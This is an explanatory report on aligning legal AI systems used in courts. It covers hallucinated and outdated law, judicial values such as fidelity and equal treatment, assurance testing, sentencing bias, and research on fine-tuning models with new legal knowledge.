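# Value alignment of legal AI systems in courts: training, grounding in legal sources, and tool use

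## Legal AI in courts and the basic terms

Legal AI is software that finds, summarises or applies law. Most of it now runs on large language models, which generate text by predicting the next word. Lawyers use them to search for cases, people without lawyers use them to write their own claims, and judges and their staff use them to summarise records and sometimes to draft text. Value alignment means making an AI system's behaviour serve stated values. In a court, those are the values of judicial work, including faithfulness to the law in force and fairness between the parties. Developers and courts pursue alignment in several ways, including training the model further and connecting it to verified legal sources. Each method removes some errors but not others.

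### Is the claim out of time?

A clerk prepares files for a judge in England in August 2026. One file holds a claim by a man in his fifties against the council that ran the children's home where he lived in the 1980s. He alleges that one member of staff sexually abused him and that another beat him. The clerk asks a chatbot whether the claim is out of time, meaning whether the man waited longer than the law allows before he sued. (Lawyers call the permitted time the limitation period.)

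The facts resemble those of *KHX v Isle of Wight Council*, which the High Court decided in July 2026, and the right answer differs for the allegations of sexual abuse and beating. English law gives most people three years to sue over a personal injury, and for someone injured as a child the three years start at the 18th birthday, according to the government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Parliament abolished that limit for victims of child sexual abuse with effect from 29 June 2026. The change applies to past abuse, but not to claims that a court has already decided or the parties have settled, according to the law firm Weightmans in *Child sexual abuse claims*. The sexual abuse allegation is therefore in time, unless the council satisfies the court that a fair hearing is no longer possible. The allegation of beating is still subject to the three-year limit and is decades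 late, but it may still go ahead because section 33 of the Limitation Act 1980 lets a judge allow a late injury claim where this would be "equitable".

A chatbot can fail the clerk here in at least four ways. The crudest is to invent a case. The answer names two parties, a year and a court, and gives a paragraph of reasoning, all in proper form, but no court ever delivered the judgment. This failure is also the easiest to catch, because a search for the citation in an official database finds nothing.

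A misreading of a real case is harder to spot than an invented case, because a search for the citation will find it. In *KHX*, the claimant's counsel argued that once a claim includes sexual abuse, the new limitation rule covers the rest of the claim too. He or she relied on *Azaz v Denton*, a 2009 decision that had treated a mixed claim as a whole under an older section of the same Act. *Court defines scope of child sexual abuse limitation reform*, in Solicitors Journal, reports that Ms Justice Obi rejected the argument. The new section sets three conditions that must all be met, and the third is that the act behind the injury was itself sexual abuse. A decision on the older section could not override that wording. Counsel may properly put such an argument to a judge, but a chatbot that presents it to a clerk as settled law misstates the law.

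The answer might instead apply a repealed rule that set the time limit for suing at three years from the 18th birthday, for the sexual abuse as well as the beating. That rule was correct until 28 June 2026, and it appears in decades of judgments and textbooks.

In the remaining failure, the chatbot states the law correctly but applies it unfairly. Suppose it gets both halves right, mentions section 33, and then recommends barring the beating allegation because memories fade. Section 33 requires the judge to consider all the circumstances, including the reasons for the delay, the state of the evidence and the conduct of the defendant. In *KHX* the judge took into account documents from earlier police investigations and a statement made before the alleged abuser's death. The chatbot's recommendation is unfair if it ignores such material or counts delay more heavily against one sort of claimant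 than another.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one of the more likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the function again, building the answer one word at a time. Developers set the weights through pretraining. They run the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and after each prediction adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable.

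No step in this procedure compares a sentence with the law. After the words "the time limit for a personal injury claim is", the continuation "three years" is probable because it often follows such words in English legal writing. If most of the relevant training text came from another country or an earlier decade, a different number might be more probable. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) advises judges in England and Wales that a public chatbot's output is the most likely combination of words and "not necessarily the most accurate answer", and that its account of the law is often based heavily on American and historic material.

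This is also why a model writes false law as fluently as true law. Legal prose is very regular. A modern English citation consists of the parties' names, a year, an abbreviation for the court and a number, and a model trained on thousands of them can produce a new one that fits the pattern but refers to no real case. Stock phrases such as "the court held that" and "applying the principle in" fit a false proposition as smoothly as a sound one. Readers therefore can't take confident legal prose from a model as a sign that somebody looked the point up.

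Such output is usually called a hallucination, meaning a false statement of law or fact, or a false claim that a source supports a statement. In the judiciary's guidance, the word covers about as much, including fictitious cases and quotations, misleading accounts of the law or how it might apply, and factual errors. The invented case, the misread case and the repealed rule are all hallucinations, but the one-sided recommendation under section 33 is not necessarily one.

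A model fresh from pretraining only continues text and may well respond to a question with more questions, so developers train it further. They use example answers, people's preferences between answers, or scores that a computer can check. This makes the model more likely to respond to the request in the form users want, and can make it more likely to write "I cannot confirm this citation" when appropriate. But further training does not give the model a register of the statutes in force, and its weights stay fixed once training ends, while legislatures keep changing the law. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists these fixed weights among the reasons a model on its own falls short in legal work, since they make wrong conclusions hard to detect or trace. For the clerk's question, a model whose training text stops in early 2026 may have seen the bill that abolished the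 time limit but no judgment that applies the new section.

Two additions give a model information from outside its weights. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages from a collection, such as a database of statutes, and has the model answer from them. Tool use lets the model call another program, such as a citation checker or a date calculator, and continue from the result.

### Authority, precedent and good law

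Whether an answer about law is right depends on authority, meaning the statutes, regulations and decisions that a court must follow (binding authority) or may weigh (persuasive authority). A precedent is an earlier decision that serves as authority for later cases. Good law is authority that is still in force for the place and date in question.

In a common law system such as England's, decisions of higher courts bind lower ones. A dispute over a car crash shows how this can affect a claim. Mr Richardson died in December 2000 in a collision with an uninsured driver. His widow sued within the three-year time limit, but her solicitors missed a deadline for notifying the Motor Insurers' Bureau, the industry body that compensates victims of uninsured drivers, so the Bureau was not liable. In March 2005, after the time limit had passed, she began a second action and asked the court to use its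 discretion under section 33 to allow a late claim. Judge Taylor, in Middlesbrough County Court, held in January 2006 that he had no power to do so, because the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, had ruled in *Walkley v Precision Forgings* (1979) that a claimant who had once sued in time could not use the discretion to rescue a second action.

On 14 June 2006 the House of Lords, in *Horton v. Sadler & Anor* (2006), departed from *Walkley*. That December the Court of Appeal, in *Richardson v Watson & Anor* (2006), let the widow's claim proceed and described *Walkley* as "no longer good law". A clerk who asked whether a court could extend time for her should have been told no in May 2006 and yes in July. Parliament had not amended section 33 in between, so a text search of the statute would not have shown the change.

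*Horton* also shows how firmly precedent binds. The county court judge, Judge Cooke, said he would have granted the claimant more time if *Walkley* had allowed it. The Court of Appeal dismissed the claimant's appeal without hearing argument, because *Walkley* bound it too. Only the House of Lords could depart from its own ruling, and Lord Bingham wrote that it did so "rarely and sparingly". A court may, however, reject authority that is only persuasive. The Bureau made an argument to Judge Cooke about which insurer should bear the loss, and the same argument also succeeded before a county court judge in Birmingham. Judge Cooke considered it and rejected it, which he could do because one county court does not bind another.

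Code-based systems start from written rules. In France, the constitution ranks highest, and treaties rank above ordinary statutes. The European e-Justice Portal's *National legislation* explains that an ordinary court's interpretation of a rule in principle settles only the dispute before it. German courts are likewise bound by statute and not by a higher court's decisions in earlier cases, according to GlobaLex's *Legal Research in Germany Between Print and Electronic Media*. A French clerk with a question about time limits therefore looks in the Civil Code, where article 2224 gives five years for most personal claims, counted from the day the claimant knew or should have known the relevant facts. For bodily injury the period is ten years, according to Eurex's *Les délais de prescription* (2026), compared with three in England.

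Putting law in a code does not make it easier to identify which rules are still good law. Before June 2008, the general limitation period in France was thirty years, under an article 2262 that a Sénat report prints beside its replacement. The general period is now five years, but it is still thirty for claims to land, as a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale confirms, so the old number still appears in correct statements of present law. If a period was already running, the 2008 statute restarts it at the new, shorter length on the day the law takes effect, but the total may not exceed what the old law allowed (Journal officiel, 2008). A claim under the general rule that arose in mid-2000 would have lasted until 2030, but the new law ended it in June 2013. A claim from March 1980 ended in March 2010, because it reached the thirty-year limit first. A model that simply adds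 five years to 2000 gets 2005, which is wrong because the five-year rule did not exist until 2008.

### Who is using the system, and for what

The harm from an error about a time limit depends on who relies on it. When a lawyer or litigant uses a model to prepare a court submission, several checks may catch the error. The other side has a strong reason to look for it, the judge may know the area, and a lawyer is professionally responsible for the submission's accuracy. People without lawyers have less protection. According to the judiciary's guidance, a chatbot may be the only advice some of them get, and they rarely have the skills to verify it.

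When a judge or a clerk uses the model as an aid, that resistance weakens. English judges need not generally describe the research behind a judgment, so the parties may never see the note in which the chatbot applied the repealed rule, and so may be unable to contest it. The judge's own reading, which the guidance insists on, must then keep the error from affecting the outcome. The guidance recommends AI for summaries and administrative work but advises against it for legal analysis and for research that the user cannot verify independently.

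When a legal AI system itself decides a case, its error becomes the outcome. A claimant who wrongly loses must find the mistake, afford an appeal and bring it in time. The error also repeats, because the same model will tend to treat the next thousand files in the same way. *Walkley* gives some idea of the harm a wrong rule can do when it has authority. It governed second actions for 27 years before the House of Lords found its reasoning unsound. Judges and the Law Commission could criticise *Walkley* because it was published in the law reports, but a wrong rule in a model's weights is not written out for them to criticise.

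This ordering has exceptions. If a chatbot wrongly tells a man that he is three decades too late to sue, he may never file, and no opponent or judge will have the chance to correct the error. The line between aiding and deciding is not always clear either. A judge who signs drafts without opening the files has handed over the decision, even if the rules still classify the system as an aid.

### Value alignment, and why accuracy is only part of it

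Researchers often treat value alignment as steering a model's output towards what people prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that the field rarely defines the values in question, while companies already market "value-aligned" products to governments. The definition here therefore requires *stated* values, because without them nobody can test whether a system serves them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) uses a related term, "legal alignment", for designing AI systems of any kind to follow legal rules, principles and methods. A delivery robot that obeys traffic law would be an example. Aligning a legal AI system with judicial values is a narrower task, which concerns how a system behaves when it does legal work for or before a court.

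Accuracy is only part of that matter, though some of the technical literature comes close to treating it as the whole. *Trustworthy Legal Reasoning* (2026), a survey of methods, organises trustworthiness around factual reliability, meaning outputs that resist hallucination and that a reader can trace to authoritative sources. A court needs both, but Mrs Richardson's case shows that they are not enough. Judge Taylor said that even with the power to extend time he would have refused, because after five and a half years the matter was "getting stale" and a fair trial had become more difficult. The Court of Appeal thought a fair trial still possible and any loss of memory more likely to help the defence. It also gave weight to the fact, overlooked by counsel in the court below, that the claim of the couple's young children was in time and would go to trial on the same issues anyway. On this point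 the two courts differed in how they weighed the circumstances, not over what section 33 provides.

Lord Bingham took "equitable" in section 33 to mean "no more (but also no less) than fair". Checking an answer against a database can establish that the section exists, is in force and lists certain factors, but not that a draft has given the children's claim due weight or that the next widow will get the same treatment. Earlier algorithms have failed in ways that such a check would not catch. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts algorithms used in criminal justice among those that fell short of principles such as equal treatment before the law.

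A developer also cannot align a legal system once and leave it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, describes alignment as an iterative process that needs regular monitoring over a system's lifetime. The need for monitoring is especially clear in law, since a chatbot that answered the clerk's question correctly on 28 June 2026 was wrong the next morning. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, sees a deeper similarity between alignment and law, in that both try to shape, through language written in advance, how a powerful decision-maker will act in cases nobody has foreseen. Courts have worked on that problem for much longer, and they have written down a good deal about what they expect of a judge.

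## The values a judicial AI system should serve

*The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct 2002*, by the Judicial Group on Strengthening Judicial Integrity, sets out six values: independence, impartiality, integrity, propriety, equality, and competence and diligence. The group adopted a draft in 2001, and a meeting of chief justices revised it in The Hague in November 2002.

The *Bangalore Principles* were written for human judges. The official *Bangalore Principles Commentary* gives propriety 72 numbered paragraphs and equality only nine. Propriety and integrity largely concern a judge's personal conduct, such as accepting gifts, and a program has no private life for such rules to govern. Litigants also need fidelity to law and reasons that the losing side can challenge, but neither has its own heading among the six in the Principles. (The Judicial Integrity Group's *Measures for the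 Effective Implementation of the Bangalore Principles* (2010) later included a heading on transparency in judicial office, which comes close to the need for reasons.) A usable list for software is therefore fidelity to law, independence, impartiality, equal treatment, competence, and reasons the parties can contest. Developers can't do much with this list until someone describes what a system with each quality would do and what a system without it would do instead.

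### What each value looks like in a system's behaviour

Fidelity to law means deciding by the rules in force, whatever outcome might seem best. The English reform of June 2026 can be used to test this. An evaluator can ask a system whether the claim against the children's home is out of time, first under the law of 28 June and then under the law of 30 June. The answer should change for the sexual abuse but not for the beating. *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) divides legal reasoning into issue, rule, application and conclusion, and identifies finding the rule and applying it to the facts as the hardest stages. The date test checks whether a system finds the right rule, but it is weak evidence of how well the system applies a rule to messy facts.

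A judge is independent if nobody outside the case can influence the outcome. With an AI system, that influence would come through whoever controls the model, perhaps a vendor that retrains it or a ministry that edits its standing instructions. If an update made the system read claims against public bodies more strictly, although no statute or judgment had changed, that would breach independence. A court could detect the change by running a fixed set of test files after every update. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (Winter, 2022) considers threats to independence a far greater long-term danger than discrimination, because advanced AI could shift power away from human judges altogether.

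Impartiality is about how the system treats the two sides of one case. A tester can reverse the order in which the system receives the submissions, or tell it that the user works for the council, and check whether a summary that is supposed to be neutral favours one side.

Equal treatment concerns different people across many cases, and is harder to test. Winter distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, a distinction most legal systems draw in much the same way. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A tester can look for it by changing only the claimant's sex in the file and running the case again. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and it is unlawful unless the criterion has a legitimate aim and is a necessary and appropriate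 means to it. A bail program that is not given the defendant's race may still use postcode, education or credit rating, which past discrimination has often shaped. Changing one word in one file won't reveal this kind of discrimination, so testers have to compare results for thousands of people.

Competence includes diligence. If 300 pages of a 900-page record are unreadable scans, a competent system reports the gap rather than summarising the other 600 as though they were the whole record. Speed also matters, since the preamble to the *Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct* cites the right to a hearing "without undue delay". But accuracy matters more, at least in American civil procedure, where *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) finds that it has almost always come first when the two conflict.

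The most disputed value on the list is giving reasons that the parties can contest. Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even a system that perfectly predicted a good judge's decisions would be unfit to judge, because a valid decision needs a rationale and the system's output would come from correlations between features such as patterns of syntax. Paar (2026), in *404 Justice Not Found*, likewise accepts that AI can sound like a judge but denies that it can effectively take over the role. If they are right, testing cannot qualify a system to decide cases, though the system might still help a judge who supplies the rationale.

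A weaker requirement, that the recommendation depend on the stated reason, can be tested. Suppose the system recommends barring the beating claim because the police documents are lost. A tester can then tell it that the documents survive. If the system makes the same recommendation but gives a new reason, the recommendation did not depend on the first reason, and the claimant's lawyer would have wasted time attacking it. Some human judges would also fail this test.

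All these tests concern the software. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Administration of Justice* (2026) instead turns principles of judicial conduct into questions for judges to ask when they use an AI system. A court needs both the tests and the questions, because a judge can misuse a system that passes the tests.

### Specification and assurance

Listing the values a judicial AI system should serve is a separate task from showing that it serves them. Winter, Hollman and Manheim (2023) base their argument in *Value Alignment for Advanced Artificial Judicial Intelligence* on this distinction. They consider a hypothetical system that could replace most human judicial decision-making, without necessarily outperforming people at everything else. They ask how anyone could align such a system with whatever goals a society chooses, leaving aside why a court should want fairness or non-discrimination.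 They think lawyers have neglected two parts of this problem, specification (stating the goal) and assurance (evidence, before and during use, that a system meets its specification). The terms come from AI safety research. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind grouped the field's problems under specification, robustness and assurance in a post that Vika (2018) shared in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*.

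A court can have good evidence that an AI system is accurate without having evidence that it treats groups equally. Courts in many American states use COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, recount that in *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on statistical studies of the program's overall accuracy. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants were more likely to receive a high score and then not reoffend, while white defendants more often received a low score and did. Both findings can be true, because a score can be right equally often for two groups and still err against one and in favour of the other.

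A court might correctly require a system to apply the law in force, but then rely on tests that the vendor ran before the law was reformed in June. Those tests can't show whether the system applies the reformed law.

The strictest proposal for assurance is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which calls for mathematical descriptions of how the system affects the world and which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof people can audit. A small part of legal work might fit this scheme. Under the French reform of 2008, a claim whose thirty-year limitation period was already running expires on the earlier of two dates, and a programmer could prove that a calculator always returns the earlier one. Nobody can define "equitable" in section 33 mathematically. For such words, assurance has to come from weaker evidence, such as experienced judges reading a sample of drafts. *Legal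 Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* accordingly treats the level of assurance as a design choice between formal guarantees and probabilistic specifications.

A developer can solve one of the two problems and fail at the other, but a vague specification still limits how much assurance anyone can give. Instead of writing a specification, a developer could let a model infer the goal from past decisions. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, call this the bottom-up approach and warn that it is vulnerable to bias in the training data.

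### How legal alignment differs

Legal alignment is a separate research programme that uses law to guide AI systems of any kind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* describes three ways to do this: have systems comply with the content of legal rules (for example, a sales program that refrains from fraud), borrow methods of legal interpretation for situations that the rules don't foresee, and use legal concepts as a blueprint for problems of trust and cooperation. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) argues that statutes and case law already contain well-developed solutions to alignment that AI systems can learn from. Part of the appeal is legitimacy, since in a democracy the public has more say over statutes than over a company's private list of principles.

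The two programmes overlap, because a judge's assistant must obey the law too, but a system can comply with the law and still serve a judge badly. For example, a chatbot could write the most persuasive lawful argument for the council, leaving out whatever helps the claimant without breaching any duty of disclosure. A law firm might be delighted with it, but it would be a terrible assistant for a judge. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* describes compliance with law as a lower bound on good behaviour, and a court needs much more than that.

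### Can there be a single target?

One argument threatens the whole project:

1. Aligning a system requires a stated target.
2. Judges and legal theorists disagree about what good judging is.
3. So there is no single target with which to align a judicial system.

The conclusion does not follow as stated, because people can disagree about a question that has a right answer. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that hard legal questions generally have one. A more careful conclusion is that there is no target all competent judges would accept, so a developer who picks one sides with some judges against others.

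In Caputo's simplified picture of adjudication, a judge looks for a rule that fits the earlier cases, but sometimes several rules fit equally well. He uses Dworkin's example of *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, in which a mother heard at home that a road accident had injured her family and suffered psychiatric injury after seeing them in hospital. Courts had previously compensated people who saw such an accident or came upon the scene. Those decisions fit a rule that careless drivers must pay for all foreseeable emotional harm, but they also fit a narrower rule that ends liability where payment would be out of all proportion to the driver's fault. Dworkin argues that the judge should choose the rule that shows the law as a whole in its best moral light.

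Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, is warier of grand theory. He argues that judges reason by analogy from one case to the next, and can agree on a result without agreeing on the principle behind it. A judge reasoning this way would ask whether a hospital ward two hours later is similar enough to the roadside.

Caputo pairs each theory with a technique for training or steering models. Dworkin's goes with Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers against written principles, and Sunstein's with case-based reasoning, in which a model compares a new problem with a stored collection of decided examples. Two developers could therefore each follow a respectable theory, build different systems, and get different answers to the mother's claim. Searching a legal database would not show that either system was wrong.

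The disagreement extends beyond theorists. Courtney Cox points out in Frazier and Cox (2026), a conversation about her forthcoming article *Hardwiring Hercules?*, that individual judges are often unsure what they ought to do. Some people answer objections to AI judges by saying that litigants have a right only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Cox replies that they are assuming we know what "better" means.

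However, Sunstein's account also suggests that if people with different theories can agree on particular cases, a collection of agreed cases could be the target for alignment. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) makes a similar point about alignment generally, arguing that reasoning about concrete facts lets people coordinate while respecting one another's values. This approach works for most routine cases but helps less with claims like the mother's, which reached the highest court because the earlier cases did not settle it.

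A second reply is that people agree more widely on procedural values than on outcomes. Dworkin and Sunstein would both condemn a judge who invented a precedent, took instructions from a minister or heard only one side. The history of the Bangalore Principles supports this, since the drafting group consulted judiciaries in more than eighty countries, from all legal traditions, before the chief justices met in The Hague. This reply is good, and most of the tests above rely on it, but it doesn't settle hard cases. Both courts that considered Mrs Richardson's late claim heard the parties and gave reasons, and they still disagreed. In such cases, procedural values can at most require a system to set out the competing considerations fairly and leave the choice to the judge.

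### The same words in common law and Chinese courts

Agreement on procedural values may also be shallower than it looks. Lim and Akdemir used judicial guidelines, case law and policy documents to compare how Chinese courts understand the usual terms in AI principles with how courts in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia understand them.

In common law courts, "reliability" chiefly means that an output is accurate in the case at hand. The parties challenge each other's citations, and judges sanction lawyers who file fictitious ones. Chinese policy seeks reliability across the whole system by controlling the inputs in advance. Officials select the judgments that court software draws on and may leave out controversial ones. Lim and Akdemir concluded that the size of the country only partly explains this approach. An engineer who wanted only accuracy at scale would include all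 the judgments and add quality controls. Leaving some out for political reasons makes "reliable" partly mean "consistent with the interpretation the state approves".

Common law and Chinese views of bias overlap. Both would consider a model defective if its predictions were systematically wrong, and scholars of both systems worry about judges relying too heavily on a computer's suggestion. They differ over discrimination, which a common law court treats as a violation of an individual's rights. In China, the main concern is that unfair rulings could harm social harmony by provoking complaints or unrest.

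Common law and Chinese courts differ most in what they mean by "transparency". In common law courts it means disclosure and reasons that allow a party to challenge a decision. In Chinese courts it largely means that supervisors can see what judges do. When a draft judgment departs from the recommendation of Faxin, a national research platform, the software logs the departure for possible review, but the parties see only the judgment and its ordinary reasons. This arrangement would pass a test of whether the system "keeps a full record" but fail a test of whether the losing side can contest the recommendation.

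The contrast is less sharp in practice. COMPAS's developer keeps its formula a trade secret, and American courts have used the scores anyway, so defendants there can't contest the weights either. Lim and Akdemir also acknowledge that Chinese judges may bring their drafts into line only superficially. They deliberately chose legal systems with very different foundations, and they expect leading European courts to share much of the common law understanding, so the comparison doesn't show that agreement on procedure fails everywhere. It does show that a specification consisting only of words like "transparent" leaves whoever interprets those words to decide what they require. A vendor that sells the same product in two countries may therefore meet the "transparent" requirement in both but serve the value behind it in only one.

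### When past sentences were unequal

Two values can conflict even within one court that has defined all its terms. Suppose a court wants a program to recommend sentences consistent with its past practice. Its records show that first-time burglars from group A typically got 12 months, while those from group B got 18 for the same conduct. If a new first-time burglar is from group B, consistency with the records would mean 18 months, but equal treatment would mean a sentence no longer than someone from group A would get.

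Deleting the group label may not prevent discrimination. Suppose that, for the same offence, past sentences averaged 12 months for group A and 18 months for group B, and that 70% of defendants came from group A. A model that is given only the offence and predicts the average will recommend 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 18 = 13.8 months for everyone. But if the model is also given postcodes, and the groups live in different districts, it can come close to reproducing the separate averages, which replaces direct discrimination with indirect discrimination.

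Equal treatment doesn't determine the sentence length either, because giving everyone 12, 13.8 or 18 months would all be equal. Twelve months would give new defendants from group B less time than people still in prison for the same offence. Either of the longer terms would increase group A's sentences to correct a wrong that group A's defendants did not commit. The choice depends on the purpose of the sentence, and somebody with authority over sentencing has to make it.

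The main reason to follow past sentences is that like cases deserve like treatment, and the old sentences broke that principle, which removes part of the conflict. Following them would still make sentencing more predictable, which matters to a defendant deciding whether to plead guilty, but predictability is a weak reason for six extra months in prison. The House of Lords faced a similar choice in *Horton*, where it departed from a settled rule and published its reasons. A developer who adjusts the training data makes the same kind of decision, usually without publishing anything.

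Leaving the training data uncorrected does more harm over time. Lim and Akdemir describe a feedback loop in systems that keep learning, in which the program recommends a longer sentence, the judge imposes it, and its results become training data that reinforce the original pattern. Judges who disagree with a recommendation may still follow it, to avoid criticism or because thousands of earlier cases seem to support it. Others may reject sound advice to prove their independence.

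Evidence from bail decisions suggests that values sometimes conflict less than people fear. Winter reports a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained an algorithm on records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and tested it on more than 100,000 other cases. In simulations, the algorithm could reduce failures to appear and re-arrests by 14.4% to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the jailing rate by 18.5% to 41.9% with no increase in crime. It could also reduce crime while narrowing racial disparities. Sunstein argues that judges give too much weight to the current charge, and so treat some high-risk people as safe and some low-risk people as dangerous.

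That result doesn't carry over easily to sentencing. The bail algorithm learned from what defendants did after release, so it could outperform the judges instead of copying them. (Re-arrest is an imperfect measure, since police may watch some groups more closely.) No later event shows how long a sentence should have been, and a developer may have only past sentences to train on.

Forcing uniformity by rule has side effects. Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 to cut judicial discretion and remove disparities, but according to *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, it unexpectedly pushed defendants into plea deals. An audit of a sentencing program could therefore find identical recommendations for groups A and B and miss an inequality that had moved into charge bargaining. The specification must define which stages of a case it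 covers, which defendants count as alike, and which past sentences are worth copying. If nobody makes these choices before training, a model fitted to the records will keep recommending roughly 12 months for one group and 18 for the other.

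## Supervised fine-tuning: learning from examples of legal work

Once somebody has chosen which past work is worth copying, the most direct way to pass it on is to have a model imitate it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a pretrained model and train it further to reproduce example answers. Each example pairs a request, *x*, with an answer, *y*, and training adjusts the weights to make this sum as large as possible across all the examples:

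log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the words of the example answer in order. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the next word, given the request and the example's earlier words. A word with probability 1 contributes 0 and a word with probability 0.05 contributes about −3, so the sum rises towards 0 as the example answer becomes more probable. Pretraining uses the same calculation, but in SFT people have selected the text, and the sum usually leaves out the words of the request.

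### A legal training pair

Suppose the request is: "A van hit a 30-year-old cyclist in Leeds on 3 March 2022. She knew at once that she was badly hurt and who was driving, and she sued on 10 April 2025. Is her claim out of time?"

The example answer first identifies the relevant facts, which are the two dates and her immediate knowledge of the injury. It then states the rule that she had three years to sue, unless the judge allows a late claim under section 33. Under that rule, the period ended on 3 March 2025, so the claim is 38 days late. The answer concludes that the claim is out of time and that the judge will need evidence of why she delayed before deciding whether to let it proceed.

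After training on thousands of such pairs, the model will very likely answer in this order and vocabulary. The training improves its accuracy on any one rule less, because every example repeats the order of facts, rule, application and conclusion, while a rarely used time limit might appear in only one. The sum also gives the word "three" no more weight than the word "therefore", although a wrong number, unlike a different connective, ruins the answer.

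*Unilaw-R1* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a fine-tuning dataset of about 17,000 examples, based mostly on multiple-choice questions about Chinese law. Each example has a question, a passage of reasoning and an answer. The data pipeline steers the reasoning towards the legal syllogism, which applies a general rule (the major premise) to the facts of the case (the minor premise) to reach a conclusion.

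### What happens when the examples contain new facts

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) made many researchers wary of using fine-tuning examples to teach a model new information, such as the June 2026 limitation reform. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues used a Google model, PaLM 2-S, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" Before training, they asked the model each question many times and classed the fact as unknown if it never answered correctly. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training set while keeping its size fixed.

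The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped early, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did almost no harm. If training went on until the model could reproduce every example, accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. The damage was worst in a model trained only on unknown facts. On test questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, this model scored 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% when training ran to the end.

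Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in newer open models. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Accuracy on previously known facts fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new ones, and stayed level when the training set contained no new facts. They traced most of the loss to overlap between new facts and stored ones. When they taught a model that an invented city with a realistic name was in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Accuracy on known facts barely fell when the invented places had random strings as names, even after the model learned a million new facts.

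That is worrying for law, where new rules tend to be worded like old ones. The new limitation rule for sexual abuse shares nearly all its vocabulary with the rule it replaced, and with the three-year rule that still governs the beating in the same file. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers also become more probable in contexts where they are irrelevant. A model fine-tuned on the reform might therefore say there is no time limit for claims over a beating or a car crash. None of these studies tested statutes, so this is a guess about where the errors would appear.

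Kaplan and colleagues also tested two remedies. The first trains only the model's attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, and freezes the rest. The model then learned the question-and-answer format and kept nearly all the old facts, but it learned only 1% of the new ones. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can learn form without learning facts, and the method suits a court that wants SFT only for the layout of a memo. The second remedy, self-distillation, keeps a copy of the model from early in training and penalises later versions when their probabilities move away from the copy's. It cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the remedy. In training on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, it cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

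Self-distillation may help less when the law changes. The experiment added facts the model lacked, whereas the reform contradicts a rule repeated in decades of legal text. A penalty for departing from the old probabilities could make that rule harder to replace. The model also needs to retain the old rule to answer questions about the law as it stood in 2025.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) takes the opposite approach and removes from the examples whatever the base model cannot already recall. Its best method splits each example answer into separate claims, generates five questions about each claim and samples two answers per question from the base model. The method keeps a claim if at least two of the questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce an answer that contradicts it. Another model then rewrites the example without the rejected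 claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

On a test about 500 real people, places and other things, evidence supported 84.2% of a 4-billion-weight model's claims, up from 76.6% after ordinary SFT. But the model made fewer supported claims, 6,157 instead of 8,059, and refused 55 times instead of twice. On a harder test, which asked for 500 short biographies, it refused 252 times. A clerk would rather read "I don't know the current time limit" than a repealed rule, but a system that declines half the questions is of little use for research. Becker and colleagues recommend retrieval or further pretraining for adding knowledge.

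All three studies used small or old models and mostly encyclopaedic facts, so the percentages may not apply to the systems courts now buy. The lesson is to use SFT to teach the form of legal work and to get the current law from another source.

### Do specialised legal models still win?

Developers built early legal models because they thought general models had been trained on too little legal text. ChatLaw and DISC-LawLLM, both released in China in 2023, combined fine-tuning on Chinese legal material with a search of legal sources. Liu and colleagues describe ChatLaw as splitting legal reasoning between several agents, so that one can extract the legal theory while another analyses the facts. SaulLM, released in 2024, was further pretrained on English-language legal text before supervised fine-tuning.

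Specialised training still helps small models. Cai and colleagues built Unilaw-R1, which has 7 billion weights, from a general model, and it beat that model by an average of 6.6 points on two Chinese legal benchmarks. They used both SFT and reinforcement learning, so the gain is not due to SFT alone.

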